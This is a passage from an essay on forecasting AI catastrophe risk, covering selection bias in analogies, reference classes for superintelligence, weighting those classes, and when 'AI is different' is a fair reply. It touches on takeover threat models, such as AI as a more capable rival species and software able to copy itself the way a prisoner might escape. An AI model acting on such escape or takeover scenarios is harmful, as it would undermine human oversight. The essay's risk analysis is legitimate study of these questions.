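This calculation assumes that the five sources are independent once you know whether the danger is real, that you know how many the advocate looked at, and that the advocate always shows an alarming one if there is one. It also assumes you learn only whether the source is alarming. Real sources overlap. Comparisons to a chimpanzee, a lion cub and a tiger cub all make much the same point. If all five sources were bound to agree, the advocate's selection would make no difference, and the one you saw would again raise the probability to 27%. In practice you also don't know how many comparisons an advocate considered and dropped.

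You would learn much more from an advocate who showed you all five. If three pointed to danger and two didn't, the probability would be 27%, and if all five did, it would be 65%. One alarming source and one reassuring source would cancel out, leaving the probability at 20%. Pairing each analogy with a rival, as Barnett's critic suggested, is therefore a good way to find out what people disagree about, but it may not change the estimate.

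Selection doesn't matter when one real case is enough to refute a general claim, as with the conquistadors.

### From one example to a reference class

To correct for selection, Barnett proposes looking for all the relevant cases, including the inconvenient ones, and counting how they turned out. Forecasters do this when they take a base rate from a reference class. One success in one attempt is consistent with a true success rate from about 2.5% to 100%. Ten successes in twenty attempts narrow the range to between about 27% and 73%, if the twenty are a fair sample.

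It is hard to decide which comparisons are relevant. The base rate for human extinction is zero if AI belongs with electricity, cars and the internet, but the outlook for humans is much worse if it belongs with the arrival of a more capable species. The reviewer who put the risk at 2.6% mentioned another class, past predictions of human extinction, all of which have been wrong. That record deserves some weight, but nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction, so it would contain only wrong ones however dangerous the past had been.

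People who have had this argument call it "reference class tennis" because each side keeps answering the other's reference class with one of its own. One participant suggested that analogies and reference classes differ in degree, and that a class is more useful the less people dispute it. Insurers can easily agree on which drivers are similar, but nobody has found a class for superintelligence that both sides accept.

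When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, they are partly making a claim about what class of thing it belongs to. *AI is not normal technology* objects that they move too quickly from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the conclusion that it is like earlier technologies. A change can be slow and still be of a new kind. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their view more directly. Among other things, it argues against their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. These claims are about AI itself, so people can look for evidence about them without first agreeing on which class AI belongs to.

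Someone who can't choose between two classes can give each a weight. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1% if AI is like past technologies and 50% if it is like a more capable rival. With weights of 70% and 30%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 16%. With weights of 95% and 5%, it is about 3%. This is the earlier formula with the second class's weight in place of m. Good historical data would make the 1% and 50% estimates more accurate, but it can't determine the weights.

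The best reference class also depends on the question. A commenter on an essay about AI forecasting thought past technologies were a good guide to how fast businesses would adopt AI, but a poor guide to whether AI could do all the mental work that people do. Electricity and television never did all that work, but nobody could explain how they would have, whereas it is fairly easy to explain how AI might.

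### When "AI is different" is a fair reply

The 2026 essay *But AI is Different* argues that believers in AI risk can dismiss any precedent by saying that AI is different. If someone points out that people have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, believers can reply that superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. If the objection is that humans and chimpanzees don't single-mindedly pursue one goal, they can say that a sufficiently intelligent system would find ways to do so. They can also answer that a smarter system would get around the shortages of computing power that limit how fast AI can improve itself.

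According to the essay, the move works for any precedent because nobody has specified the future system, so its defenders can add whatever difference they need and assume that enough intelligence will overcome any obstacle. The essay gives this as the reason people who know the same facts estimate the risk at anywhere from 1% to 50%.

It adds that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so predictions about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable. This is a good reason for modesty, but predicting isn't always harder than explaining. An insurer can predict roughly how many cars will crash next year even if investigators can't agree on what caused one particular crash. The insurer can draw on millions of similar crashes, but forecasters of superintelligence have no comparable record.

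One commenter, Luci, who claimed to be an autonomous AI agent and admitted having a stake in the matter, replied that the objection applies to both sides, because it takes as much confidence to put an unprecedented system into a class as to take it out of one. On this view, the reasonable response is wide uncertainty, which is a reason for caution when one of the possible mistakes is far worse than the other.

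Luci is right about the symmetry, but people can still tell a good use of "AI is different" from a bad one. A good use names a specific difference and shows that it affects the key relation. For example, some software can copy itself, unlike an escaped prisoner, and engineers can test how easily a given system could do so. But "it would find a way" applies equally to every obstacle. Anyone who says this should be able to name something a superintelligence could not do and say what evidence would change their mind.

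Anyone who rejects a precedent because AI is different has to apply the same standard to precedents that support their view. Someone who dismisses the history of technology because AI is unlike anything before it can't then rely on evolution or the conquistadors without explaining why those comparisons still hold. Collier finds a similar problem in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They think future systems will be too different from current ones for today's research to help much, but the best evidence that such systems are coming is how quickly current ones are improving. Sceptics can make the same mistake if they treat AI as an ordinary technology when they discuss its history but, when an experiment goes badly, say it is too unusual to judge.

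Pointing out a real difference between AI and past technologies doesn't by itself show that AI is dangerous. Suppose a sceptic argues that engineers have always fixed new technologies as problems appeared. If there is an 80% chance that this will work for AI, with a 1% risk of catastrophe if it does and 30% if it doesn't, the overall risk is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 7%. If someone then points out a difference that cuts the 80% to 20%, the risk rises to about 24%. Nearly all of that comes from the 30%, which needs a separate argument about what AI would do if engineers couldn't fix it in time.
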